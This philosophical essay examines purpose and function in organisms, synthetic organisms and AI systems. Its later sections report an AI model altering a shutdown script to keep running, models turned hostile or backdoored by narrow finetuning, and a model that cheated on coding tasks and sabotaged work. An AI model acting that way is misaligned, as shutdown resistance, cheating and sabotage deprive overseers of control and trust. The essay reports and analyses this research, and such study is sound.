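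A mechanist will agree that it is not in the genes alone. The voltages come from ions, and *Recreating cellular dedifferentiation processes using weak electric fields* (2026) describes how the resulting electric fields start chemical reactions and switch genes on. *Exploring Instructive Physiological Signaling with the Bioelectric Tissue Simulation Engine* (2016) presents software that simulates these processes from the movements of ions through cells and tissues. Biologists can also produce two-headed planarians without octanol, by reducing a single protein, β-catenin, that normally helps cells at the rear form a tail. An electrical circuit with two stable states could account for the worms' lasting memory of the treatment, since it stays in whichever state it was last pushed into, like a light switch. The worm's genes supply the parts of the circuit but need not determine its present state.

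The mechanist's explanation is better supported because the mechanist can say what to change to get a different worm. On this explanation, the pattern is still real and still governs what the parts become. But it is a physical state of the worm's tissue, which a drug can alter in three days, and Aristotle and Aquinas did not think of form that way.

The two-headed worm is also awkward for the view that form sets a standard. If the worm's form is whatever it reliably regrows, then octanol gave it a new form and nothing is wrong with it. It also passes the test Aristotle used against Antiphon, since two-headed worms come from two-headed worms. If it still has the form of an ordinary planarian, as a Thomist would probably say, then the second head is a defect, but the form no longer explains how many heads the worm will grow. The worms whose heads returned to their usual shape fit the Thomist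 view better, but a circuit with only one stable state would also return to its usual state.

Austin and Walsh could correctly say that a planarian can grow one head or two, depending on what happens to it, but a list of everything an animal can develop into does not identify any of the results as a mistake. On the selected-effects theory, two heads are a mistake because the planarian's ancestors survived by regrowing one head and a tail. To call two heads a mistake without appealing to ancestors, someone would have to show that they make the worm worse at keeping itself alive. The same task would arise for organisms that laboratories assemble from loose cells, whose shapes no ancestor had.

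## Whether purpose depends on history

If a planarian's second head is a mistake only because of the animal's ancestry, then nothing in the development of an animal without ancestors could be a mistake of this kind, and its heart would have no purpose. Philosophers have tested this consequence by imagining a man without ancestors, and biologists have since built living things that had no ancestors of their own kind.

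### The man from the swamp

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning struck it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts, because it had never learned a word or met the people it seemed to recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts a similar case that Boorse used in 1976, in which rabbits came together by accident. Boorse claimed that their parts would still have functions.

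Suppose that Swampman's heart pumps well. On Cummins's account, pumping is its function, as it was in Davidson, because it helps to explain how the blood circulates. On the organisational account, pumping is not a function at the first instant, because Swampman's body has not yet maintained anything. It becomes one soon afterwards, when his heart muscle is alive only because the heart has been supplying it with blood.

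Swampman's heart has no function on the selected-effects theory. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, accepts this without reservation, saying that none of his organs works properly or improperly except relative to an observer's interests. On her view, if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

This is harder to accept if Davidson had a hole in the septum of his heart, because Swampman would then have one too. A surgeon would offer both men the same operation. Millikan can agree that Swampman needs it, but neither she nor Cummins can say that his heart is malfunctioning. An organisational theorist can, provided that having a body organised like a human being's is enough to put Swampman in the same class as human beings.

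An Aristotelian has to decide whether Swampman has a human form. If a form is an organised capacity to live in a certain way, he seems to have one, since he can eat, heal and learn. Aristotle believed that some animals, including eels and some insects, arise without parents from mud or rotting matter. Avicenna went further and held that animals of every kind could arise from a suitable mixture of the elements. Aquinas rejects this in the *Summa* because he thinks nature produces each effect by a fixed means, so what naturally comes from seed cannot naturally come about in any other way. He also held that God creates each human soul directly, so in his view Swampman would be a man only if God had given him such a soul.

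Modern Aristotelians would do better to grant that Swampman has the form. Feser says that we can discover a vine's ends by examining the vine, and if we examined Swampman we would find the same ends as in Davidson. Modern Aristotelians would then have to admit that an accident can produce something with ends of its own. Aristotle's argument in *Physics* II.8 does not rule that out, because it concerns only what happens always or for the most part. But Aristotle also appealed to the parent to explain how an end can be in place before growth begins, and Swampman has no parent.

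### Can an imaginary case refute a theory of function?

Selected-effects theorists reply that Swampman shows only how people use words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander argued that in nature only a process of design, counting natural selection as one, produces anything as intricate as an eye. We therefore habitually infer functions from intricate structure, which misleads us about impossible cases. Fred Dretske, another defender of historical theories, imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car, except that its fuel gauge does not respond to the fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, although we are tempted to say it is.

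Millikan's own reply concerns what makes a group worth studying. Students can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit their genes from other frogs and have faced similar selection. She calls such a group a "real kind". Swampman resembles Davidson because they have the same physical make-up, and Davidson resembles other people because they share ancestors, but nothing connects Swampman with people in general. We can predict that he will salivate at the smell of food only because the story makes him a copy of someone who does. Millikan concludes that no single empirical science covers both him and us.

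In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau takes up Millikan's comparison with water and H₂O. We can imagine a different liquid that looks and tastes like water, but this is no objection to chemistry. However, Papineau says that teleosemantics would be false if there were plenty of actual Swamppeople.

Papineau, like Millikan and Neander, defends a version of teleosemantics, the view that what a belief or desire is about depends on its biological function. The view seems to imply that Swampman believes and wants nothing, and a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked Papineau whether it would then be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that they might still be conscious. The student pointed out that most people think pigs are conscious and eat them anyway. Papineau conceded that killing a Swampman for meat would be wrong, and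 concluded that our moral concern depends on what beliefs and desires do for someone, not on how they arose.

The appeal to consciousness also has a difficulty, because if Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that looks like a state with content. Some defenders, including Dretske, avoid the problem by denying that he is conscious.

The comparison with water is also open to question. Peter Schulte objects that being H₂O explains how each sample of water behaves, whereas a history of selection does not explain what a brain state does now. Papineau (2022) answers in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* that history explains why certain features occur together across many cases. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, agile flight and large mouths or beaks because selection shaped each to catch insects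 in the air. He argues that selection likewise explains why systems that represent the world are alike in many different animals. This is a good reason to mention selection when comparing species, but the present structure of any one animal still explains how it works, and Papineau allows that theories of representation that leave out history can be "perfectly productive".

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, uses Swampman in a way that avoids the argument about kinds. In this thought experiment, one neuroscience laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and neither knows which man it has. Both would build equally good models of how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. Similarly, if a scientist disables part of an animal's brain and the animal performs a task as well as before, this suggests that it was not using that part for the task.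 Richmond infers that explanations of abilities such as memory and navigation do not rely on a history of selection, but grants that an account of how brains evolved does.

The same holds for hearts. A cardiologist could explain Swampman's circulation without asking where he came from. But he has a heart only because lightning happened to produce one, and what hearts do plays no part in that explanation. The selected-effects theory correctly implies that his heart has no function in the sense that explains why a part is there. Its defenders go too far if they say this is the only sense in which a heart can be for pumping, since a doctor needs a sense that also applies to Swampman.

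### Mutations, antibodies and new skills

The Swampman problem also arises for real organisms, because every inherited trait had a first bearer. Suppose a mutation alters a protein in one bacterium so that an antibiotic no longer binds to it, and the cell survives a treatment that kills its neighbours. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, concedes that neither Millikan's theory nor Garson's gives such a change a function when it first appears, because some selection has to come first. The delay is short in bacteria, which can divide several times a day. Still, the altered protein protected the first cell in the same way it protects that cell's descendants.

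Antibodies and learned skills are different, because evolved mechanisms produce them. Millikan's derived functions, which explained the cuttlefish's new pattern, apply here too. Roloff sets out how they work with the dance that tells honeybees where to find nectar:

1. Selection favoured the bee's dance-producing mechanism for making dances that match the position of the nectar, whatever that position is. Millikan calls this a relational function.
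2. If today's nectar is to the southeast, the mechanism now has the more specific function of producing a dance that means southeast.
3. The dance itself has the functions that the mechanism performs by means of it, which are to make other bees fly southeast and to bring in nectar.

A bee's dance can have a function even if no bee has ever danced in exactly that way before. Similarly, in 2020 millions of people made antibodies to a coronavirus that was new to humans. Selection favoured the immune system for multiplying antibodies that bind to whatever invades the body, so these antibodies had the derived function of binding to this virus.

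Garson objects that Millikan first denies functions to things without ancestors and then needs a second device to restore them. Roloff replies that the device adds nothing, because saying that a bee's dance is for sending bees southeast only restates the mechanism's function with today's location filled in. Garson also thinks the device is too limited to account for thoughts about communism, since a bee can vary only a few features of its dance. Roloff answers that this limit applies only to bees. If people have a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they come across, someone who hears about democracy for the first time can form a concept whose function is to store information about democracy.

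Roloff's defence is convincing for dances and antibodies, where biologists can say fairly precisely what selection favoured, but weaker for skills. A mechanism for learning whatever brings rewards could give a function to nearly any habit, including a drug habit. Garson and Papineau argue that drugs bypass the normal process by releasing dopamine without the usual reward, so the resulting habits have no derived function. Roloff replies that a product can keep its derived function when the process that made it has gone partly wrong, just as a false belief is still a belief. But Millikan requires only that the process resemble the normal one "in some undefined degree", which leaves it unclear how abnormal the process can be before the habit has no derived function.

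Swampman would have no derived functions, because his learning mechanisms have no functions to pass on. On Garson's theory, however, he would start to acquire functions as soon as some of his synapses displaced others. After a year, the connections he used for reading might have functions, although his heart would still have none.

### Machines made of frog cells

Xenobots are clusters of living cells from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues designed the first ones by computer (*A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, 2020). Their program began with random arrangements of passive blocks and contracting blocks, simulated how far each arrangement would travel in ten seconds, and replaced the worst with altered copies of the better ones. They ran this search 100 times from different starting points, then discarded designs that failed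 when the contractions became irregular or that nobody could build.

The researchers built the chosen design by letting embryonic frog cells clump together, carving the clump with forceps and a fine hot wire, and adding cells that become heart muscle. They made six copies and filmed them over 27 ten-minute runs. The xenobots moved in the direction that the simulation predicted and travelled much less far when upside down, so the design affected their movement. The xenobots lived for days or weeks without food and closed up when cut.

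These xenobots have no ancestors of their kind, but selection still shaped them. The search kept this arrangement of muscle because earlier versions of it moved well in simulation. A selected-effects theorist could therefore say that the arrangement is for moving, if a simulated body counts as an ancestor of a real one. The purpose also came from the people who told the program to look for movement. The muscle cells descend from cells that selection favoured for pumping blood, which they cannot do in a xenobot because it has none.

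The search did not select for self-repair, which probably comes from the frog, whose skin cells close wounds. Under the organisational account, self-repair is still a function, because closing a cut helps to keep the xenobot in existence. Surprisingly, movement is not a function under this account, because the xenobot lives on nutrients already stored in its cells and travelling across a dish does not renew them.

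The case that movement has a purpose is stronger in a later experiment. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, put clusters of frog cells among loose ones. The moving clusters pushed loose cells into piles, and some piles became new clusters that looked and moved like the originals. The researchers had not altered the cells' genes, and concluded that this ability does not have to evolve specifically. They also used a computer to find a better shape for the parent clusters, a C like Pac-Man. The Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* quotes Kriegman as saying that these parents led to great-great-grandchildren.

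Saborido, Mossio and Moreno proposed that a parent and its offspring can count as stages of one longer-lasting system. If so, moving is a function because it helps to maintain that system. Under the selected-effects theory, moving has no such function in the first generation. Selection also could not easily improve the C shape, because the offspring were balls and would not inherit a better one.

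### Human cells that learned no new genes

Anthrobots come from adult human airway cells, and no computer chose their shapes. In the airways, these cells carry cilia, tiny moving hairs that sweep mucus out of the lungs. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, grew single cells in a gel for two weeks, and each became a hollow ball with its cilia on the inside. They dissolved the gel and moved the balls to a thinner liquid. Within about a week, the cilia were on the outside and many of the balls could swim.

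The anthrobots were 0.03 to 0.5 millimetres across and lived for 45 to 60 days. Of the 2,281 that the team followed for three weeks, about half never moved. The rest travelled in circles, straight lines or less regular paths, at 0.005 to 0.05 millimetres per second. Small round anthrobots with evenly spread cilia mostly stayed where they were, while those with cilia concentrated on one side tended to circle. Anthrobots could cross a gap that the researchers had scratched in a sheet of human nerve cells, and they also caused such gaps to close.

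Human evolution did not select airway cells for their ability to repair nerve tissue in a dish, so on the selected-effects theory the repair is a lucky accident. It might have a derived function if selection had favoured a mechanism that builds whatever tissue suits a cell's surroundings, but the experiment did not test for one. Closing the gap in the nerve tissue does not seem to keep the anthrobot alive, so it is not a function on the organisational account either. On Cummins's account, the cilia have the function of propelling the anthrobot, whatever they did in the lungs. If doctors one day use anthrobots to repair nerves, repair will be their purpose in the same way that cutting is the purpose of a saw.

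### Levin's space of patterns

Michael Levin, who worked on the xenobots and anthrobots as well as the two-headed flatworms, thinks such cases need a bolder explanation. In 2025 he argued that new living forms draw on a space of patterns that exists independently of physical things, somewhat like Plato's Forms. He models this space on mathematics. Some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, perhaps because they then seldom coincide with predators that have shorter cycles, but no fact about cicadas explains why 13 and 17 are prime. Levin suggests that the same space also contains patterns of anatomy and behaviour, and that building a new kind of body lets these patterns appear in the physical world.

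Mathematics explains some things that history does not. The small round anthrobots probably stay put because their cilia are evenly spread and push in all directions, so the pushes cancel out. This would be true of any such ball, whatever its origin, but the explanation still depends on the cilia as a physical cause. Prime numbers help explain the cicadas' life cycles only together with predators and natural selection. Neither example shows that a pattern can build a body, or that a body has the pattern as its goal.

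Levin himself, writing with fellow xenobot researcher Josh Bongard, offers a simpler explanation in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (Bongard and Levin, 2023). They suggest that, besides instructions for a frog, evolution produced cells that live as flat skin when their neighbours make them and form a swimming ball when left alone. On this view the xenobot is new, but the abilities of its cells have a long history, and biologists can investigate them by changing the cells or their surroundings. Gumuskaya and colleagues, for example, found that thicker culture media produced smaller anthrobots that moved less. Levin hopes that experiments with new bodies will map his space of patterns. To support his claim over the simpler explanation, the map would have to help biologists predict what cells will build in cases where knowledge of the cells and their surroundings is not enough.

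## AI systems as artifacts with purposes given by people

Xenobots blur Aristotle's contrast between nature and craft, because people chose their shape but living frog cells did much of the rest. A language model seems easier to classify. No part of it was ever alive, companies build it to do work for customers, and its purpose seems to come from those companies, as a bed's purpose comes from a carpenter.

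Unlike a bed, an AI agent can work on a task for hours without anyone directing each step. In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagines shuttles that weave by themselves and remarks that master craftsmen who had such things would need no assistants. He still counts them as tools. A shuttle that weaves without a hand to guide it can still get its purpose from the person who wants the cloth.

*Antiqua et nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, likewise calls AI a product of human intelligence. Catholic teaching follows Aquinas in treating the soul as the form of the body, and the document says that the two make up a single nature. It concludes that human intelligence is bodily and relational, and that a machine that processes data cannot match it. This argument is about human beings, and the document does not argue that an AI system has only an accidental form, or that its ends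 come from outside for that reason.

### Subgoals that nobody specified

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) compares AI systems with Aristotle's example of a bed. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, as wood burns by nature, but neither silicon nor an algorithm tends by nature to serve customers or earn a high reward. People impose those ends through design, training and deployment.

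Fourie adds that an AI system has many layers. Chips are the matter of a computing system, which is the matter of a trained model, which is the matter of a service that an institution uses. People can impose a different end at each layer, and these ends may conflict. For example, training may reward a chatbot for answers that people like, while the company that runs it wants revenue and the user wants the truth.

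This picture is meant to explain what AI researchers call instrumental goals, aims such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any other aim. Fourie thinks many of them follow by hypothetical necessity, as a saw's need for iron follows from its use. A bed has to be stable and roughly level for people to sleep on it, although nothing in the nature of wood requires this. Similarly, if training rewards a system for planning far ahead and resources are scarce where people deploy it, the system may have to acquire resources to reach its end, even if no designer asked for that.

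Other cases are more like that of Aristotle's creditor, who met his debtor in the market by chance. The training data, a user's request and some limit of the computer system may combine to produce behaviour that nobody aimed at and that the imposed end does not require. Fourie concludes that neither sort of behaviour is a bug that engineers can simply remove, so people should expect and manage both, for instance by limiting how far ahead a system plans.

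The explanation is incomplete, because a thing can be hypothetically necessary for an end without anything supplying it. A saw needs iron, but a smith has to fetch it. A system that needs more computing power and cannot get any will fail at its task. So Fourie also needs the premise that training has produced a system able to work out what its task requires and act accordingly. Moreover, extra resources are often helpful rather than necessary. A bed must be roughly level to be usable, but a program can usually answer a question with the computer it already has.

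Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that it had given OpenAI's model o3 a series of simple maths problems and let the model find out that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 altered the shutdown script so that the computer stayed on. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still altered the script in 7 of 100 runs.

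As Fourie's account would suggest, o3 can finish the problems only if the computer stays on. But the drop from 79 runs to 7 also shows that "manage, don't eliminate" is too simple. A means is necessary only for a particular end in particular circumstances, so people can sometimes remove the need for it by changing the end. The seven remaining runs are harder to explain this way, because avoiding shutdown was not necessary for anything the instructions permitted.

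### Machines that do not maintain themselves

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) also traces the goals of AI systems to people, but rejects the argument that such systems will tend to seek power and resources. This disagreement comes from Heylighen's view of what a value is. A thirsty animal looks for water, and a plant sends its roots deeper, but a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Living things constantly rebuild their own parts and die if the process stops, so some conditions are good for them and others bad. Evolution has given them internal ways to tell these apart in time, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry.

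Heylighen argues that AI systems have no inherent values, only "acquired preferences" that they learn from human text and feedback. A language model does not produce its own components, and if the power fails, the data centre's staff have to restart it. It always produces something other than itself, such as an answer, and any goals it sets serve a goal that came from a user.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, draw a similar contrast between a thermostat, whose end comes from a designer or user, and an organism, whose parts help maintain the system they work in. They add that this contrast alone does not separate every organism from every possible machine. That caution is sensible because machines could change. Fourie mentions research on whether AI systems could copy themselves across networks and acquire the resources to keep running. A system that paid for its own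 servers and replaced their failing parts would meet much of Heylighen's standard.

Today's models may already be parts of self-maintaining systems. A company sells access to a model and spends part of the income on the electricity, repairs and engineers that keep the model available. If the organisational account applies to companies at all, the model contributes to an organisation that maintains it, as a transplanted kidney contributes to the patient's body. Bringing in revenue would then be one of the model's functions. But because the arrangement maintains the company, the model would have this function only as part of the company, and the function would not give it a goal of its own.

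Heylighen is therefore right that current models do not maintain themselves, but his argument does not show that only self-maintenance could give a system purposes of its own. A virus cannot copy itself without a host cell's machinery, yet biologists say what its parts are for, and selected-effects theorists can explain why biologists are right to do so.

The argument is weaker as reassurance that AI will not compete with people. Heylighen says that animals seek dominance because their ancestors had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness, which is more likely to lead them to flatter their users than to seek dominance. This removes one reason to expect power-seeking but leaves Fourie's, since a model with no inherited drive to survive could still disable a shutdown script because the shutdown would interrupt its task.

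Heylighen also objects to this kind of reasoning because a system trying to maximise some measure of value in the real world would face more possible outcomes than any computer could evaluate. That is a problem for a perfect maximiser, but o3 did not have to evaluate every possible outcome to find the script that was about to stop it.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems are not conscious because they do not maintain themselves as living things do. Even if they are right, this leaves open whether AI systems have purposes, since in Aristotle's account an oak grows for the sake of an end without being conscious.

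### Parts that nobody wrote

A carpenter decides where every joint in a bed will go, but engineers let the training algorithm set a model's parameters. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even designers with full access to the process may not understand how a network learns. This is the main difficulty in comparing a model to a bed, because it is unclear whose purpose a part serves if nobody knew it would be there.

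A small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart in 2023 illustrates the difficulty. They had trained it to add whole numbers on a kind of clock with 113 positions, so that 100 + 20 comes to 7. Nobody told it how. The researchers found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

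Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w sets the angle of each step on the clock. Some parts of the network computed the sines and cosines, and others multiplied them. No engineer planned any of this, but it seems natural to say that those parts were for doing these calculations.

According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), some philosophers base an artifact's function on its designers' intentions or its users' practices, while others apply causal-role or historical accounts to artifacts too. The comparison with the bed depends on makers and users, and they were not thinking about cosines.

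In 2024 the philosopher Hurshman used this point to argue that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from anyone's intentions. An engineer can intend a part to do something only if they have some belief about the part and how it works, and engineers lack such beliefs about the inner workings of these networks. The whole model could still have a purpose that people gave it.

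Iwan Williams replied in a talk at ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Williams argues that people can give a part a function without knowing that the part exists. The proposal has two steps:

1. An AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training consisted of predicting the next piece of text.
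2. A component of the system has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F.

Williams supports the second step with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Modern researchers have traced its durability to minerals that form tiny plates and resist cracking. The Romans could not have known about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and Williams says that the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates. The example suits trained networks well because the builders chose the ingredients, and reactions with seawater then produced a structure that nobody had designed.

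One intention about the whole system can give purposes to many unknown parts, which answers Hurshman's argument. In Nanda's network, some parts have the function of computing cosines because this helps the network add, which is what people built it to do. Cummins would also have called this their function, but only relative to someone's decision to explain how the network adds. Williams thinks deployment functions also set a standard. People expect the system to add correctly, so a part that stops making its usual contribution has malfunctioned.

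The definition does not quite give this result. Under it, a part has a function only if it contributes, so a broken part seems to lose its function, as a failing heart did on Cummins's account. Williams can point to what the part did before it broke, or to what it does in an undamaged copy of the same model. Neither reply gives a function to a part that has never worked. The carpenter's plan could tell us what such a part of a bed was meant to do, but the parts of a trained network have no plan.

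The account also has trouble separating function from luck. Suppose a knot in a bed's timber happens to stop a slat from slipping. The knot helps hold up the sleeper, so by the second step that is its function, although most people would call it a lucky accident. Someone might accept that the knot has this function, as organisational theorists accept that a nose has the secondary function of holding up glasses. But then the example of Roman concrete does not show that the minerals had a function in any stricter sense than the knot does.

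Unwanted behaviour raises a different problem. Suppose an ordinary user gives o3 some maths problems and it disables a shutdown script to finish them. The parts of the model that led it to do this helped solve the problems, so disabling the script was apparently one of their functions. Williams could reply that people want problems solved only by acceptable means. That seems true, but users seldom have a list of unacceptable means in mind, and may not think of this one until it has happened.

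Williams developed the account to explain what a model's internal states represent, such as whether a pattern of activity stands for grapefruit or only for the word "grapefruit". A component misrepresents if its function is to carry information about grapefruit and it fails to do so. Rival accounts derive such functions from what training reinforced. Williams argues that researchers who study models' internals mostly want to know how the parts affect the tasks people now use a model for, and that training may have suited the model to something else.

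Deployment functions therefore reasonably describe what a part does for us, and they preserve the comparison with the bed, but they do not explain why the part is there. The Romans' wish for a lasting harbour helps to explain why there was concrete in the sea, but not why plates formed in it. We need the chemistry to explain the plates, just as we need the history of training to explain the cosines.

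### One character or a bundle of habits

If a model has purposes of its own, it should be unified enough for them to belong to it. Fourie says artifacts are less unified than living things because their organisation comes from outside. Researchers can partly test a language model's unity by training it on one kind of task and then looking at its behaviour elsewhere. If the model has something like a single character, related changes should appear in many places, whereas if it is a bundle of separate habits, the rest of its behaviour should stay much the same.

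In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The training unexpectedly changed the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that said AI should enslave human beings. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the figure was about 6 per cent.

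The flawed code alone did not produce the effect. When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become hostile. The training seems to have changed something more general, such as how the model treats the people it is supposed to help.

OpenAI researchers later gave a clue about what that might be, reporting in 2025 that similar training strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model. The pattern was otherwise most active on words spoken by villains and other morally dubious characters. Directly strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

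Improvements can also spread beyond the cases used in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

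Other evidence also suggests that models learn some behaviours as a bundle. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain marker. The model gave hostile answers to other questions when the marker was present, but almost never without it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks would also sabotage their work. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

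Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than the result of one experiment, but his team studies the company's own models. The assessment is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who show that good conduct can spread from one setting to another, but not that developers can rely on this.

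The most likely explanation is that a model uses some of the same machinery in many situations. Training that changes this shared machinery has broad effects, while training that adds a response to particular cues has narrow ones. A model would then be more unified than a list of separate habits, but less unified than a person whose character is the same at home and at work. People are not perfectly consistent either, so this is a difference of degree.

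None of these researchers compares a model's character with form in Aristotle's or Aquinas's sense, and it is easy to take the comparison too far. A change can spread through a whole thing without involving a substantial form. Heat spreads through a pan of water, for example, and Aquinas counted it as an accidental form. A substantial form would have to make the system's parts what they are. But the chips are silicon whatever the model's character, and the same parameters can produce hostile answers when a marker is present and helpful ones when it is absent.

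Even complete consistency of character would not be enough to give a model a substantial form. Aquinas thought character was strongly unified, since a person could not fully have one moral virtue without the others. Yet he classed virtues and vices as habits, which are qualities of something that already exists. A generous man who becomes cruel is still the same man, with the same substantial form. By the same reasoning, retraining a model until it turns hostile, and then until it is helpful again, would only replace one accidental form with another.

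The experiments make it harder to say what a model's goals would belong to. In the test with the marker, one set of parameters produced two patterns of behavior, and a company can run thousands of copies of the same parameters at once. Someone who claims that a model has a goal of its own must say whether the goal belongs to the stored parameters, to one of the characters they can produce, or to a single running copy.

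## Training as a kind of selection

Training produced the parts of a trained network that compute sines and cosines. Deployment functions, which come from what people use a model for, don't account for this origin. On a rival view, training gives these parts their functions much as natural selection gives traits theirs, whether or not a designer intended them.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) defend a version of this view. They argue that parameter settings that reduce a model's errors tend to survive training, just as traits that help animals reproduce tend to survive in a population. On their view, a setting's function is its role in reducing the loss. They accept that mutations are random, whereas training moves parameters in a direction calculated to lower the loss, but they think this does not matter because both are processes of optimisation that supply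 a goal and a standard of normal performance.

This would solve two problems for deployment functions. If training built up a part because it helped, the part would keep its function after it broke. Parts that help only by luck, like the knot that happens to stop a bed's slat from slipping, would have no function, since their help doesn't explain why they are there. Whether training can do this depends on how closely it resembles selection, and in one simple case the two match exactly.

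### When learning follows the replicator equation

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses among several options, and option i always brings a reward r_i. The program keeps a score s_i for each option. Under a rule called softmax, the probability p_i of choosing option i is proportional to e^(s_i). Reinforcement learning then changes the scores to raise the average reward, r̄ = Σ p_i r_i.

One way of doing this, natural-gradient learning, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. It leads to an equation from evolutionary theory:

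1. If each score s_i rises at a rate v_i, the softmax rule implies that p_i changes at the rate p_i(v_i − v̄), where v̄ is the average of those rates, weighted by the probabilities. An option gains only if its score rises faster than average.
2. Natural-gradient learning raises each score at a rate equal to the option's reward, so v_i = r_i. (Adding the same amount to every rate would change nothing.)
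3. Therefore dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄).

Biologists call this the replicator equation. In their version, p_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i, and r_i is that type's fitness.

If a program chooses between two options with rewards of 1.05 and 1, and starts by choosing the better one 1 per cent of the time, its average reward is 1.0005. The better option's probability therefore initially rises at a rate of 0.01 × (1.05 − 1.0005), or about 0.0005 per unit of time. It passes one half after about 92 units. The better heart imagined earlier, with the same starting share and advantage, needed about 95 generations to reach a majority. The figures differ only because generations come in separate steps.

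Most training does not use the natural gradient. Ordinary gradient learning changes each score at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), so the score of an option that the model seldom tries hardly moves. With the same two options and the same step size, the better one needs about 1,080 units to pass one half. A useful mutation that is half as common spreads half as fast at first, but when a rare option is half as likely, ordinary gradient learning raises its probability only about a quarter as fast. An established habit therefore has a large advantage over a better one that the model rarely tries. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" in a simple model of how the starting point affects reinforcement learning.

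### One model and no rivals

All of a language model's answers depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one answer changes the probability of others. Training resembles evolution in this respect, because a single gene can also affect many traits.

A more important difference is that gradient descent does not need competing variants. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its loss is (θ − 3)². If θ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the first step takes it to 0.6, the second takes it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. An evolutionary search would make several copies of the model with slightly different values of θ, test them all and discard the worst. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss at the current value of θ to calculate which way to change it, so it needs only one copy.

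Goldstein and Levinstein think optimisation is enough without competition. But a soap film on a bent wire also settles into a shape that keeps its surface area small, and nobody thinks any part of the film is there to reduce the area. Something other than optimisation must distinguish a trained network from a soap film.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) offers a better argument. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Butlin attributes functions to features that persist because of natural selection or learning from feedback. Both processes can build complex adaptations step by step, and both produce systems that reach a result reliably in varied conditions. Soap films and Boorse's leaking hose have neither complex adaptations nor this reliability. Butlin adds that every real learning method itself has a function, which comes from either natural selection or designers.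 An artificial network's learning method gets its function from designers so, on this view, the network's functions depend partly on people after all.

On Garson's theory, a trait gains a function by lasting longer or multiplying more than its rivals. The options in the softmax program fit this theory fairly well, since their probabilities must add up to 1 and one can rise only if others fall. But the single parameter θ does not fit, because it displaces nothing.

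Larger networks can fall in between. Nanda and colleagues' adding network first memorised examples and only later came to rely on sines and cosines. Its training also penalised large parameters, so the memorising and calculating parts competed for a limited total parameter size, and the calculating parts won. On Garson's theory, they may have acquired their function by winning. But the same parts would then have no such function in a network that had never memorised anything, and it seems odd for a function to depend on that. Defenders of trained functions would do better to rely on feedback, as Butlin does, than on competition.

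### Which stages of training concern the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some parts of a language model have functions that concern the world and not only words, even though the model first learns to predict text. They call predicting the next piece of text the model's proximate function, and ask whether the model also has ultimate functions that prediction serves.

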